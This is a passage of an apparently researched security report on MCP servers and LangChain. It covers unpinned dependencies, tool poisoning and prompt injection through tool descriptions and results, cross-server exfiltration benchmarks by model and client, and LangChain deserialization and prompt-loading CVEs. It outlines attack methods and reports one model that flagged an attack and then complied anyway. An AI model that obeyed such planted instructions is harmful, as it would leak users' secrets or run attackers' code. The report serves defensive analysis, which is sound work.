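During Bharti's study, 75.2% of the entries never changed. Kraishan's 51.1% is not directly comparable because it leaves out servers with a single version. Kraishan's count gives 21% for the whole registry, which is fairly close to the 24.8% that changed in Bharti's study. The studies cover different periods and Bharti counted a change in any field, so the two figures should not be expected to match exactly.

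The 5% of servers that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes, so the daily rate is a poor guide to how many servers change over a month. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If every entry had the same independent chance of changing each day, about 36% would change at least once within 30 days (1 − 0.9853³⁰ ≈ 0.36). Bharti measured 11.9%, because the same servers kept changing. Only 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days.

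Those descriptions are summaries that the registry limits to 100 characters. The model instead reads the tool descriptions that the server sends to the client, which Bharti did not observe. An unchanged registry entry is therefore no evidence that the server itself is unchanged.

Bharti also asked whether reviewers of registry descriptions could save effort by rechecking only the servers that had changed most in the past. Rechecking the top 5% would have caught about a fifth of the already known servers whose descriptions later changed. Few servers had changed before the ranking was made, and roughly half of the later changes were on servers that did not yet exist. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, which happens about 39 times a day across the registry, and reviewing the whole registry at regular intervals.

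Bharti runs mcpindex.ai, a commercial service that screens these descriptions, and so has a financial interest in regular rechecking. Bharti discloses this in the paper and has released data from which most of its numbers can be recomputed. The main finding is that most entries stay the same for months, which does not obviously help sell the service.

Remote servers are much less stable than their registry entries. Only 133 of the 19,099 servers that Bharti saw in the registry were missing from it at the end, but *MCPEvol-Bench* found that the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. *Exposed by Design* (2026) looked for MCP servers that anyone on the internet could reach, and 41.6% of the ones it confirmed had disappeared about three days later. Some were probably experiments or had only moved to another address. But a directory can keep listing a server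 long after its operator has abandoned it. If the server's domain expires, a stranger can register it and receive requests from any client that still uses the old address.

### Fifteen sets of dependencies under one version

Neither registry study covers dependencies, which can change without a new record in the MCP registry. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes an example that James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight found in the company's lab. A server on an administrator's workstation ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, even though it was configured to run one exact release and nobody had changed the configuration. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed versions, including its cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

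In one week, the workstation's MCP servers made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall. Malicious code in any of the dependencies would have run with the same access.

The cause was that `uvx` ignored the project's lock file when it installed the package. The lock file covered every package, including indirect dependencies, and was *hash-pinned*, meaning that it gave a hash for each file so an installer could refuse a file that differed from the one the developers had used. `uvx` instead read the package's declared dependencies and chose about 60 packages afresh from PyPI whenever it rebuilt the environment.

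The coding assistant started one server 162 times in a week and mostly reused a stored environment, but the cache still held 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days. A malicious release available for 40 minutes, as LiteLLM's was in March, would have about a 1.4% chance of coinciding with a rebuild on such a machine. Among a thousand such machines, about 14 would install the release if their servers depended on the package and accepted its newest version.

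Corelight then examined 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, about two thirds, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or container image build. Lagermann added that every administrator he had spoken to used at least one such server. Neither the servers nor the administrators were a random sample, so the proportion may not hold for MCP servers in general. Two thirds is far above Kraishan's 2.75% for unpinned dependencies, presumably because Kraishan's scanner looked for dependencies with no version limit and would not flag one specified as "2.0 or later".

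The ways of fixing a server differ in how much they cover:

| What the user fixes | What stays the same | What can still change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Package name only, or `@latest` | The name | The server and all its dependencies |
| Exact version or Git commit | The server's own code | The dependencies |
| Lock file with hashes, if the installer uses it | The server and every listed package | Online services, and anything the server downloads while running |
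| Digest (hash) of a container image | Everything inside the image | The same as with a lock file |
| Web address of a remote server | The address | Everything behind it |

The publisher of a Git repository or container image can move a version label to different code. An attacker with the publisher's access can do the same, as attackers did with Trivy's labels. Archestra therefore recommends pinning containers to a digest, which nobody can redirect to another image.

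Corelight tested the strict method on five servers. It chose an exact commit for each server, installed the server once from a hash-pinned lock file and turned off update checks. It also changed the configuration to start the installed program directly instead of through `uvx`. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started the five servers 457 times, and the list of installed packages matched the original every time.

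This result is unsurprising, since nothing was left that would have reinstalled the packages. But it shows that the servers could run without constant updates and did not replace their own packages in the background. The method is practical for a company because it requires no change to MCP or the servers.

A malicious file can still have a matching hash. Anyone who created a lock file during the 104 minutes when LiteLLM 1.107.0 was on PyPI could have pinned that malicious version, and the installer would then have installed it on every machine that used the lock file.

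### The cost of frozen code

Frozen code doesn't receive security fixes either, and it misses more of them the longer it stays frozen. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions `uvx` would have installed that day, including some important for security. A company that had frozen LiteLLM before version 1.83.7 would have avoided the malicious release in October but kept the connection-test flaw that attackers were exploiting by June.

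Lagermann deals with this by freezing the code of the servers he maintains and searching it every night for known vulnerabilities. If he finds one, he updates the server the next morning and records what changed. A lock file makes the search easier because it lists exactly what to look for. Help Net Security pointed out in its report on abandoned MCP servers that scanners that rely on a project's dependency files have nothing to read when an assistant starts a server through `npx`.

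The nightly search finds only flaws listed in a vulnerability database. The four flaws that Glow Labs found in Anthropic's old example servers had no CVE numbers, so a scanner that relies on CVE numbers would have missed them. A frozen copy of an abandoned server also stays vulnerable until its owner replaces it, however often they check for updates.

Freezing a server's version only delays malicious code unless someone judges whether each update is safe. Docker pins the servers in its MCP catalogue to exact commits and has two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, review the changes before it accepts a newer commit. A person makes the final decision. The agents can read far more code than Docker's staff could, but attackers who target the servers' users can also target the agents by putting instructions to them in comments in the new code.

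## Tool descriptions that instruct the model

The host adds an MCP server's tool list to the model's input, usually every time it calls the model. The server's author can therefore influence the agent even if the agent never calls any of the server's tools.

### Documentation and commands in the same field

Tool descriptions exist to influence the model. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) explains that they let the model work out why and when to use a tool's inputs, as well as what those inputs are. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools and found that 65% of the tool descriptions gave only the tool's basic function, while 77% of the descriptions of individual inputs set conditions for use.

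Some harmless tool descriptions contain commands. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, collected 125 harmless descriptions from ten servers, and at least six directed the model to a related tool, for example with an instruction to use `read_text_file` instead. A model that ignored all such commands would choose tools badly, so it has to follow some and reject others, although both kinds arrive in the same field of the tool list. Markers in the input separate this list from the user's request, and training makes the model treat the two differently, but no mechanism forces it to. Ordinary programs never read the documentation of their libraries, whereas a model reads the descriptions of its tools. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that the model takes these descriptions as trusted context and that traditional software has no equivalent attack.

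A tool's description can influence how the model uses another server's tools, as a harmless example shows. Suppose the developer with the mail server also connects a calendar server, whose author lives in Britain and has written in the description of `list_events` that dates should have the day first. The host puts both servers' tool descriptions into the model's input. The user then asks the agent to email an American colleague about a meeting on 5 March. The model calls only `send_email`, but it may well write the date as 5/3, which the colleague may read as 3 May. The mail server is unchanged, and the calendar server's author has no access to it.

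In tool poisoning, an attacker deliberately uses a tool's description to ask the model for something harmful, such as the contents of a private file. The security company Invariant Labs described the attack in April 2025 and demonstrated it in Claude Desktop and Cursor, according to Shaikh and Montaruli. Users rarely notice the attack because most hosts show them little more than a tool's name when the agent uses it.

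### Instructions in tool results and influence between servers

An attacker who wants to change a tool description has to control the server, for example by publishing it or taking over its maintainer's account. To put instructions in a tool result, the attacker only has to write an email, web page or forum post that a legitimate tool will later read.

A tool's description is in the model's input from the start of the session, while its results arrive only after the agent calls the tool. Comparing hashes can reveal a changed description but doesn't help with results, which normally differ from one call to the next.

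*MCP-ITP* (2026) reports that attack methods developed for tool results are much less successful in tool descriptions. It therefore presents a program that automatically generates poisoned descriptions. These lead the agent to misuse a different, genuine tool, so the agent never has to call the poisoned one. Shaikh and Montaruli report a success rate of 84.2% for the program.

In the calendar example, too, one server influenced how the agent used another. MCP keeps the servers' messages apart, but the host puts text from all of them into one model's input, so an attacker can use the agent to do things the malicious server can't. A remote weather service can't open files on the user's machine, but an agent that also has a file server can open them and include their contents in its next weather request.

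### When the attacker gains initial access

A stdio server is already running when the model reads its tool descriptions, so an attacker who controls the server already has initial access. A poisoned description then mainly helps disguise the theft, as with the rogue server that SANDWORM_MODE planted.

An attacker who controls only a remote server or a web page has no code on the user's machine. If the attacker's text leads a coding agent to download and run a program, the attacker gains initial access through the agent. If it leads the agent to forward emails or delete records, the attacker misuses access the agent already has, and can do so only while the agent keeps reading the text. Such misuse can also lead to initial access. If the agent sends out an SSH key, the attacker can log in with it later, without the agent.

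The agent's tools therefore largely determine the outcome. An agent that can only read a calendar and send email can leak a password reset link, but it can't install a program.

### Attacks through honest tools

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks that need no malicious server. The attacker places instructions on a web page or in an email. To carry them out, the agent must be able to bring in the outside text, read private data and send that data somewhere.

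To find out how common these abilities are, Zhao and colleagues collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from three public directories. They used a language model to flag 5,666 tools based on their descriptions, then ran those tools in a real client and confirmed that 1,062 (8.7% of all tools) had at least one of the three abilities. These belonged to 370 servers (27.2%). A server with one of these abilities is not necessarily flawed, since some tools are meant to fetch web pages or send email. Only two servers offered all three abilities, so most attacks of this kind need several servers, which MCP users usually have.

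They next tested ten combinations of tools, mostly from popular servers, ten times each in Cursor with its default model and automatic execution. Nine combinations sent out private data at least once, which is the result the paper emphasises. Overall, 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The combination of a web page fetcher, a file reader and Gmail worked eight times out of ten. One combination never worked, probably because the agent would have had to hide a work plan in the name of a music collection.

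Zhao and colleagues also used the web page, file and Gmail combination to compare models in five clients: Cursor, Cline, Cherry Studio, Claude Code and Codex. They tried three wordings five times each.

| Model | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 75 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 |
| Cursor's automatic choice (Cursor only) | 9 of 15 |
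| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (not in Cursor) | 45 of 60 |

The model mattered most, but the client was not irrelevant. Nine of the 12 successful attacks on GPT-4.1 took place in Codex.

### The same tools with and without MCP

In January 2026, Maloyan and Namiot asked whether the protocol itself makes such attacks easier. They ran 847 attack scenarios on three 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. In one version the agent reached its tools through MCP servers, and in the other it called equivalent functions directly. They put the attack instructions in documents that servers offered, in tool results and in *sampling* requests, which a server uses to get text from the host's model. They did not test poisoned tool descriptions.

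Attacks succeeded in 26.4% of cases with direct calls and 52.8% with MCP. The gap was widest in attacks that used one server to influence the use of another, which succeeded in 19.7% of cases with direct calls and 61.3% with MCP. The success rate also rose with the number of connected servers, from 47.8% with a single hostile server to 78.3% when four non-hostile servers were also connected.

Maloyan and Namiot blame the lack of isolation between servers. This fits the rise from one server to five, since each new server gives the attacker more tools to misuse. It explains the gap between MCP and direct calls less well, because direct calls also put every result into the same input. The hostile text and the tools' functions were the same in both versions, so it is unclear why the models behaved so differently. The doubling needs to be replicated, preferably with current models, before anyone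 treats it as a property of MCP.

### Seven clients, four poisoned tools

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) compares seven MCP clients tested in November 2025. Each client connected to a server with a poisoned tool, and the user made an ordinary request, such as adding two numbers. The four poisoned tool descriptions tried to make the agent read private files, record every use of other tools, create a deceptive link, or download and run a script. "Partial" in the table means that an attack worked only with warnings or limitations.

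| Client | Private files | Recording tool use | Deceptive link | Remote script |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

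The paper's conclusion reports a 0% attack success rate for Claude Desktop, which is correct only if the partial result isn't counted as a successful attack. No client was safe in all four tests.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because the clients did not all use the same model. Most ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Langflow used Claude Opus 4, and Cursor ran with its default settings, which use several models. Cursor's poor results could come from the client, the model or both. In addition, many of the safe results were refusals by the model. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because they run in a terminal, which has no clickable links to disguise.

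The remote script test is the most relevant to initial access, but its result is weaker than it appears in the table. Cursor and Cline downloaded and ran the script when "explicitly instructed", and the example given for Claude Desktop is a request typed by the user. The test therefore shows that these two clients did not block a script downloaded from a stranger's server, but it is less clear that a poisoned tool description alone would have led them to run one.

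The often repeated figure of 72.8% comes from an older benchmark, MCPTox, where OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate among 20 models. Shaikh and Montaruli note that MCPTox counted the calls that models tried to make, whether or not those calls had any effect.

### Twelve frameworks in July 2026

Shaikh and Montaruli ran a much larger test from 22 to 24 July 2026. They combined 12 setups (11 agent frameworks, including LangChain, and OpenAI's API without a framework) with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for 9,720 tests. In each test, the agent had access to a legitimate server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a made-up secret. The user made a harmless request. A separate web server recorded whether the agent contacted the attacker's address and whether the secret arrived.

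Excluding errors and skipped tests, the attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 tests (22.9%). The secret verifiably reached the attacker's address in 255 tests (2.8%). In about half of the successes, the model called a tool on the malicious server that only simulated sending data. The 22.9% is therefore a good measure of how often models followed the attacker's instructions, but not of how often a real attacker would have obtained a secret.

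None of the frameworks checked the descriptions before passing them to the model. The attack success rate was 24.2% for LangChain and within about two percentage points of that for eight of the other setups. The exceptions had mostly accidental causes. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it rejects two tools with the same name, which stopped 14 of the 45 scenarios before the model was involved. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the calls the model requested.

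For LangChain, the test program merged the two servers' tool lists itself and kept the malicious tool when names clashed. LangChain's figure therefore partly reflects the researchers' decision. A developer who kept the legitimate tool instead might see fewer successful attacks.

The differences between models were far greater:

| Model | Successful attacks | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
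| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 of 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 of 533 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

A model's good result in one test is evidently a poor guide to its result in another. Two of these models did very differently in the 2025 toolchain study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack in that study but failed 77 times in this one, while DeepSeek-R1 failed in three quarters of attempts in that study but was among the most resistant models in this one. The earlier attacks came through a web page and these came mostly through tool descriptions, and the clients and wordings also differed.

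In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as an attack and then made the harmful call anyway, so a warning in an agent's output does not prove that the agent stopped.

Shaikh and Montaruli reported their findings to four organisations, and all of them declined to treat the behaviour as a vulnerability. LangChain said its library "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". MCP's maintainers pointed to the host's review of tool calls, and Microsoft said the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. These answers are reasonable when a company wrote the server itself, but they give little help to a developer who found one in a public directory.

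### Results on newer models

Several tests from October and November 2026 cover newer models, but they put the hostile text in the data that agents read, not in tool descriptions. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) used AgentDojo, a common set of test tasks for agents, with models that included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. With the usual attacks, whose goals have little to do with the user's task, a single attempt succeeded in at most 2.2% of cases. When the attacker instead wanted a wrong result close to what the user had asked for, the rate ranged from 3.4% for Claude Opus 5 to 16.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With three attempts, the rate reached 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

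Revising and retrying an attack helps an attacker even more. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), fixed instructions on web pages succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks across seven agents. When the attacker could revise the text and make up to 64 attempts, the rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and at least 79% for the other five. Many of these attacks only changed the agent's answer. For attacks that had to change something in an application, Claude Sonnet 5's rate was 8%.

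An attacker could revise a poisoned description this way in private, using the same model as the victims, and publish only the version that works. Tests with fixed descriptions, including those of Shaikh and Montaruli, therefore probably make the best models look safer than they are.

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra as coding agents that controlled robots. Instructions hidden in emails, vendor updates and device driver output succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases, and no model refused or asked for confirmation. Robot control differs greatly from the office tasks in the other studies, so these results are weak evidence about MCP in particular, but they show that the newest models are still vulnerable in at least one setting.

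### Rare in published servers

Poisoned descriptions are much rarer in public servers than these success rates might suggest. Kraishan's census found no openly worded case, and he puts the share at no more than 0.027% of scanned servers. That limit is too low because the scanner looked for poisoning only in tool definitions, which it recovered from just 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it downloaded. By the same formula, zero cases in 4,238 repositories gives a limit of about 0.09%. Both limits cover only instructions that the scanner could recognise.

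The laboratory rates apply only to users who have already connected a malicious server, so they don't measure the risk of using MCP. The registry's figure doesn't cover a server that an attacker sends to one company or adds to one machine, as SANDWORM_MODE did.

Attackers may prefer other methods, such as malicious code like the line in `postmark-mcp`, because a poisoned description has to persuade the model and usually fails against a good one. Anyone who requests the tool list can also see the description. Poisoned descriptions become more attractive when the attacker can't run code on the victim's machine, as with a remote server.

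### Better models or limits outside them

One argument for relying on better-trained models is that they have improved a lot. In the July test, Claude Sonnet's failure rate fell from 14.5% in version 4.5 to 1.9% in version 5. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company. Models can also judge a sentence by its meaning, while simple filters can't. Shaikh and Montaruli built a filter that looked for typical commands, encoded text and unusual length. It caught only 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged nine of the 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they mentioned a related tool. A resistant model also protects users without taking away any of their tools.

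But training does not reliably make each new model safer. Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli took their scenarios from published techniques, so a model may have done well partly because it had seen similar attacks in training. Even at Claude Fable 5's rate of 0.4%, a poisoned description read by 10,000 agents would succeed against about 40 of them.

Limits outside the model work regardless of how convincing the text is. The kind of attack Zhao and colleagues describe fails if the agent can read private files but can't send anything to a new address. *APEX-Harm* (2026) gives another reason for such limits. Several models in its tests were highly resistant to hostile text, but attacks that replaced a script the agent needed for its task succeeded in 81% to 84% of cases. The agents often ran the script without reading it, so they had no chance to refuse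 its instructions.

The drawback is that limits also block useful work. Maloyan and Namiot measured this for attacks between servers:

| Flow of data between servers | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Only with the user's approval | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Forbidden | 8.7% | 61.8% |

The proposed MCP extension asks the user by default, but its reported attack success rate of 8.7% is for forbidding the flow altogether. A company that adopted the default should expect a rate closer to 31.7%, or higher if its staff approve requests out of habit. Adding a rule to the model's instructions took less effort but was less effective, leaving the rate at 47.2%.

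The evidence favours limits enforced outside the model for actions where one mistake would be serious, such as running downloaded code or sending credentials to an unknown address. Few ordinary tasks need either action, so blocking them should make agents fail far fewer tasks than the third they lost when no data could pass between servers. A permission rule would be too crude for the many smaller decisions, such as which instructions in a document to follow, and the choice of model matters more there.

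## How LangChain rebuilds objects from saved data

Outside data can also harm an agent without influencing the model. If an application saves a tool's result and later loads it, LangChain's code may turn part of that data into a working program object. Creating the object can send a web request or fetch a password.

LangChain represents a chat message as an object that holds the text, the sender and functions other code can use. Objects disappear when the program stops, so a program that needs one later has to write it out as text (*serialization*) and rebuild it from that text (*deserialization*). Applications save conversations so that users can continue them later, and they store model answers to avoid paying for the same answer twice. Teams also save and share prompts and chains (fixed sequences of steps, such as filling in a prompt and sending it to a model). Some LangChain functions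 save and reload objects internally, for instance while streaming an agent's intermediate steps, and developers who call them may not realise this.

A program rebuilds an object by looking up its *class*, the code that defines that kind of object, and running the class's *constructor*, the function that sets up a new object. Most constructors only store the values they receive, but some open a file or contact a server. Anyone who controls the saved text may be able to trigger those actions.

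### The `lc` key

LangChain saves objects as JSON, a text format in which a *dictionary* is a set of named values. `dumps()` writes each LangChain object as a dictionary that contains the reserved key `lc`, the path to the object's class and the values for its constructor. `loads()` reads the text and builds an object from each dictionary in this format, leaving other dictionaries as plain data. `dumpd()` and `load()` do the same without converting to and from text.

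The loader compares the class path with a list of allowed classes and stops with an error if the class isn't on the list, according to *load* in LangChain's reference documentation. An attacker therefore can't use this format to call arbitrary Python functions, only to create objects of LangChain's own classes and those of some partner packages.

LangChain replaces passwords and keys, such as a model provider's key, with references in the saved text. Each reference is also marked with `lc` and names the secret it replaces. The loader can then look up an environment variable with that name and insert its value. This keeps secrets out of saved files, but the saved text then determines which secret the loader fetches.

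### CVE-2025-68664, a missing escape

This format is safe only if LangChain itself added every `lc` key. Until December 2025, `dumps()` did not ensure this, because it copied ordinary dictionaries into its output unchanged, even if they came from outside and contained an `lc` key. The flaw had been in LangChain for two and a half years when the security company Cyata (2025) discovered it. Its researcher had been studying the loading code, where nothing was obviously wrong, and only later noticed that the saving code lacked a step.

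An attack could go as follows:

1. The attacker gets a dictionary with an `lc` key and the name of an environment variable into data that the application handles, such as the metadata of a model's reply.
2. The application saves the data, and `dumps()` leaves the dictionary as it is.
3. The application loads the data again. The loader finds what looks like one of LangChain's own references to a secret and replaces it with the variable's value.
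4. The secret is now in the conversation history or a log, where the attacker may be able to read it.

In step 3 the application loads only data that it saved itself, so its developers had little reason to distrust it.

Cyata also found a way to steal secrets without seeing the application's output. LangChain's class for Amazon's Bedrock model service sends a web request as soon as its constructor runs. An attacker could choose the address and include the value of an environment variable in the request. LangChain's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), describes a narrower risk. It lists three packages whose classes an attacker could create, and the Amazon class is not in any of them. Cyata's account is probably more accurate on this point, because it identifies the class and explains what its constructor does.

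Running code was harder, and Cyata found no way to do it just by loading a saved object. A saved prompt can use Jinja2, a template language that can execute Python code, but the code runs only when the application fills in the template. The flaw therefore mainly exposed secrets. An attacker can still use these to get into other systems, since environment variables on a server often include logins for databases and cloud accounts.

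GitHub rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, according to the CVE record published by GCVE (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) assessment works out to 8.2. The two ratings differ on whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable software. The theft of a cloud key does cause damage beyond LangChain, so 9.3 is defensible, but neither score reflects how many applications meet the conditions for an attack.

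LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of `langchain-core`. `dumps()` now puts any outside dictionary that contains `lc` in a marked wrapper, and the loader removes the wrapper and returns the contents as plain data. LangChain also changed the loader's defaults so that it accepts only classes from `langchain-core`, rejects Jinja2 templates, and reads secrets from environment variables only if the developer sets `secrets_from_env=True`. Docker's *CVE-2025-68665* describes the same flaw in the JavaScript edition, which has a separate CVE number.

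### How outside data reaches the loader

Few applications let strangers submit a saved LangChain object. According to LangChain's advisory, the most common attack route is the model's reply, where "most common" presumably means most likely, since the advisory reports no actual attacks. A reply object has fields for additional data besides its text, and an attacker who gets instructions to the model may be able to influence those fields.

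The dictionary has to arrive in a field that preserves its structure. If the model writes text that looks like a dictionary, LangChain saves and reloads it as text and does not build an object from it. Cyata wrote that a single prompt could trigger the flaw, but neither Cyata nor LangChain published an example that starts from a prompt, so it is hard to judge how easily a model would put a dictionary in the right field.

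The author of a malicious tool can supply the dictionary directly, without relying on the model, if the application keeps the structure of tool results when it saves the conversation. Many tools return structured data, and Cyata advises developers to distrust tool results and retrieved documents as well as model replies. A remote MCP server would gain the most, because it normally receives only messages and could now obtain keys from the agent's process. A stdio server already runs on the user's machine, but the flaw could give it environment variables that the client had withheld.

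LangChain listed 12 uses of its software that could expose an application. Some handle the application's own data, including uses of the message history and two older streaming functions. Others, such as loading documents for a search index or answers from a cache, are a risk only if an outsider can write to the store. Version 2 of the streaming function `astream_events` was not affected.

An application was therefore vulnerable if it ran an old version of `langchain-core`, accepted structured data from outside, and loaded that data with one of these 12 features. A simple chatbot that stored nothing and passed only text to the model was probably safe. Cyata still recommended updating rather than relying on a check of these conditions, because LangChain does much of the saving and loading internally, where a developer can easily miss it.

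### CVE-2026-44843, too many allowed classes

The stricter list from December protected only code that used the default. Three older functions could make the loader accept every class that LangChain can save, including those of partner packages. They were `astream_log()`, version 1 of `astream_events()`, and `RunnableWithMessageHistory`, which adds earlier messages to each new request. All three were already among the 12 uses in the December advisory.

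LangChain published the new flaw on 8 May 2026, according to OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2555* (2026) covers a related problem with shared prompts, while the full advisory for this flaw is in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* (2026). An application is exposed only if all of the following are true:

- It accepts structured input, such as JSON, from users or over the network.
- It doesn't reduce that input to a fixed, harmless format before passing it to LangChain.
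- The attacker's dictionaries or lists remain intact in the data that LangChain records about the run.
- The application uses an affected function that later loads this data.

A service that takes one text field from each user is unlikely to be vulnerable, because it doesn't meet the second condition. All four conditions may be met if a service passes the whole body of a web request to LangChain.

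An attacker could realistically forge messages by sending a dictionary that describes a message from the AI or the developer. LangChain turns it into a message object and stores it in the conversation, so the model receives it with every later request. As with the earlier flaw, the attacker may also be able to create an object that reads credentials or contacts a server.

MITRE's *LangChain* (2026), the flaw's CVE record, gives it a score of 8.2. Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 of `langchain-core` fixed both the flaw and an error that let some outside dictionaries avoid the wrapper introduced in December. LangChain also deprecated the three functions, so applications that use them should move to newer functions.

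### Prompts as files and prompts from strangers

A prompt file can refer to other files, such as one with sample questions and answers. `load_prompt()` and a related function opened any path listed in the prompt file. This is a *path traversal* flaw, which lets an attacker use a path to reach files outside the intended folder.

*LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026) describes how an attacker could target a website where customers share prompts. The attacker publishes a useful prompt for support staff but replaces its examples with the path to a file on the website's server. When someone loads the prompt, the server reads that file into it.

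The functions opened only text, JSON and YAML files, but Tokarev points out that many programs, including Docker and Microsoft's Azure tools, keep credentials in these formats. The attacker can't run code this way but may find the login to a company's container registry and could use it to publish a malicious image.

Corgea's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions* reproduces LangChain's advisory on the flaw, CVE-2026-34070. LangChain fixed it in `langchain-core` 1.2.22, which rejects absolute paths and paths that lead out of the current folder. LangChain called the `load_prompt` functions undocumented, whereas Tokarev described them as documented and public. LangChain has deprecated them and plans to remove them in version 2.0.

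Prompts can also come from LangSmith, LangChain's platform for developing and monitoring agents. Anyone can publish prompts on its public hub, and a prompt can include model settings, such as the web address that receives the model's requests. If a prompt sets this to an address its publisher controls, an application that loads the prompt may send the publisher its conversations and the key for its model provider. This doesn't require a bug in the loading process, because custom addresses are a supported feature.

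The flaw, CVE-2026-45134, let LangSmith's library load strangers' prompts without warning. The library now refuses to do so unless the developer sets `dangerously_pull_public_prompt=True`. OSV advises developers to set it only after reviewing the prompt itself, even if they trust the publisher. The library still loads prompts from the developer's own organisation without this option, so an attacker with a stolen LangSmith key could alter one of those prompts instead.

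### Features that require trust

LangChain calls saved prompts and models "executable configuration" and expects developers to review them as they would review code. Its documentation and advisories name a number of features that are safe only with trusted data:

| Feature | What it allows | LangChain's condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `load()` or `loads()` with the default list, `core` | Creating LangChain's own messages, prompts and documents | Trusted data only |
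| `allowed_objects="all"` | Also creating connections to model providers, with any address | Trusted data only |
| `secrets_from_env=True` | Reading any environment variable that the data names | Fully trusted data only |
| `init_validator=None` | Loading Jinja2 templates, which can run Python code | Trusted data only |
| `allow_dangerous_paths=True` | Reading files from any folder | Trusted prompts only |
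| `dangerously_pull_public_prompt=True` | Loading a stranger's prompt | Review the prompt first |
| `include_model=True` | Loading a prompt's model settings as well | Avoid for outside prompts |
| Shell tool | Running commands that the model writes | Isolate the tool from the rest of the system |

LangChain made `core` the default in December 2025 to improve security. In *docs*, a draft description of threats written for LangChain in April, Kennedy (2026) still called it the correct choice for untrusted data. LangChain now describes it as unsafe for that purpose in its documentation, and recommends either the `messages` option, which allows only chat messages, or a short list chosen by the developer. However, a comment in the sample code on the same page marks the default as recommended, so a developer who copies the sample gets the setting that LangChain warns against.

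Kennedy's draft also explains that the shell tool passes on the model's commands without checking them. LangChain designed the tool this way and relies on separate settings to isolate it. If a company uses the tool without those settings, anyone who can influence the model has a way to run programs on the company's server.

Under LangChain's disclosure policy, such cases are not vulnerabilities. The company accepts a report of prompt injection only if the injection can be used to exploit a flaw in the framework's code, which would include CVE-2025-68664. It excludes problems that appear only after a developer relaxes a secure default, as well as problems in deprecated functions. The last exclusion could leave users exposed, because many applications presumably still use the three old functions, and someone who finds another flaw in them has less reason to report it.

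### One library in many products

Tokarev notes that a company may have LangChain installed without knowing it, because another library can bring it in as a dependency. TechRadar's *LangChain framework hit by several worrying security issues* reported more than 60 million combined weekly downloads of LangChain and LangGraph. Even allowing for repeat downloads, a flaw in `langchain-core` affects a lot of software.

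MITRE's record of the `load_prompt` flaw (2026) includes Red Hat's list of its affected products. By mid-July, three and a half months after the flaw became public, Red Hat had released fixes for Ansible Automation Platform 2.5 and OpenShift AI 3.3. It still listed OpenShift Lightspeed, an AI assistant, as affected without naming a fixed version. An affected product contains the vulnerable code, but an attacker can exploit that code only if the product passes outside prompts to it.

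Companies that do know they use LangChain can still update the wrong package:

| Flaw | Score | Package | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-68664 | 9.3 | `langchain-core` | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
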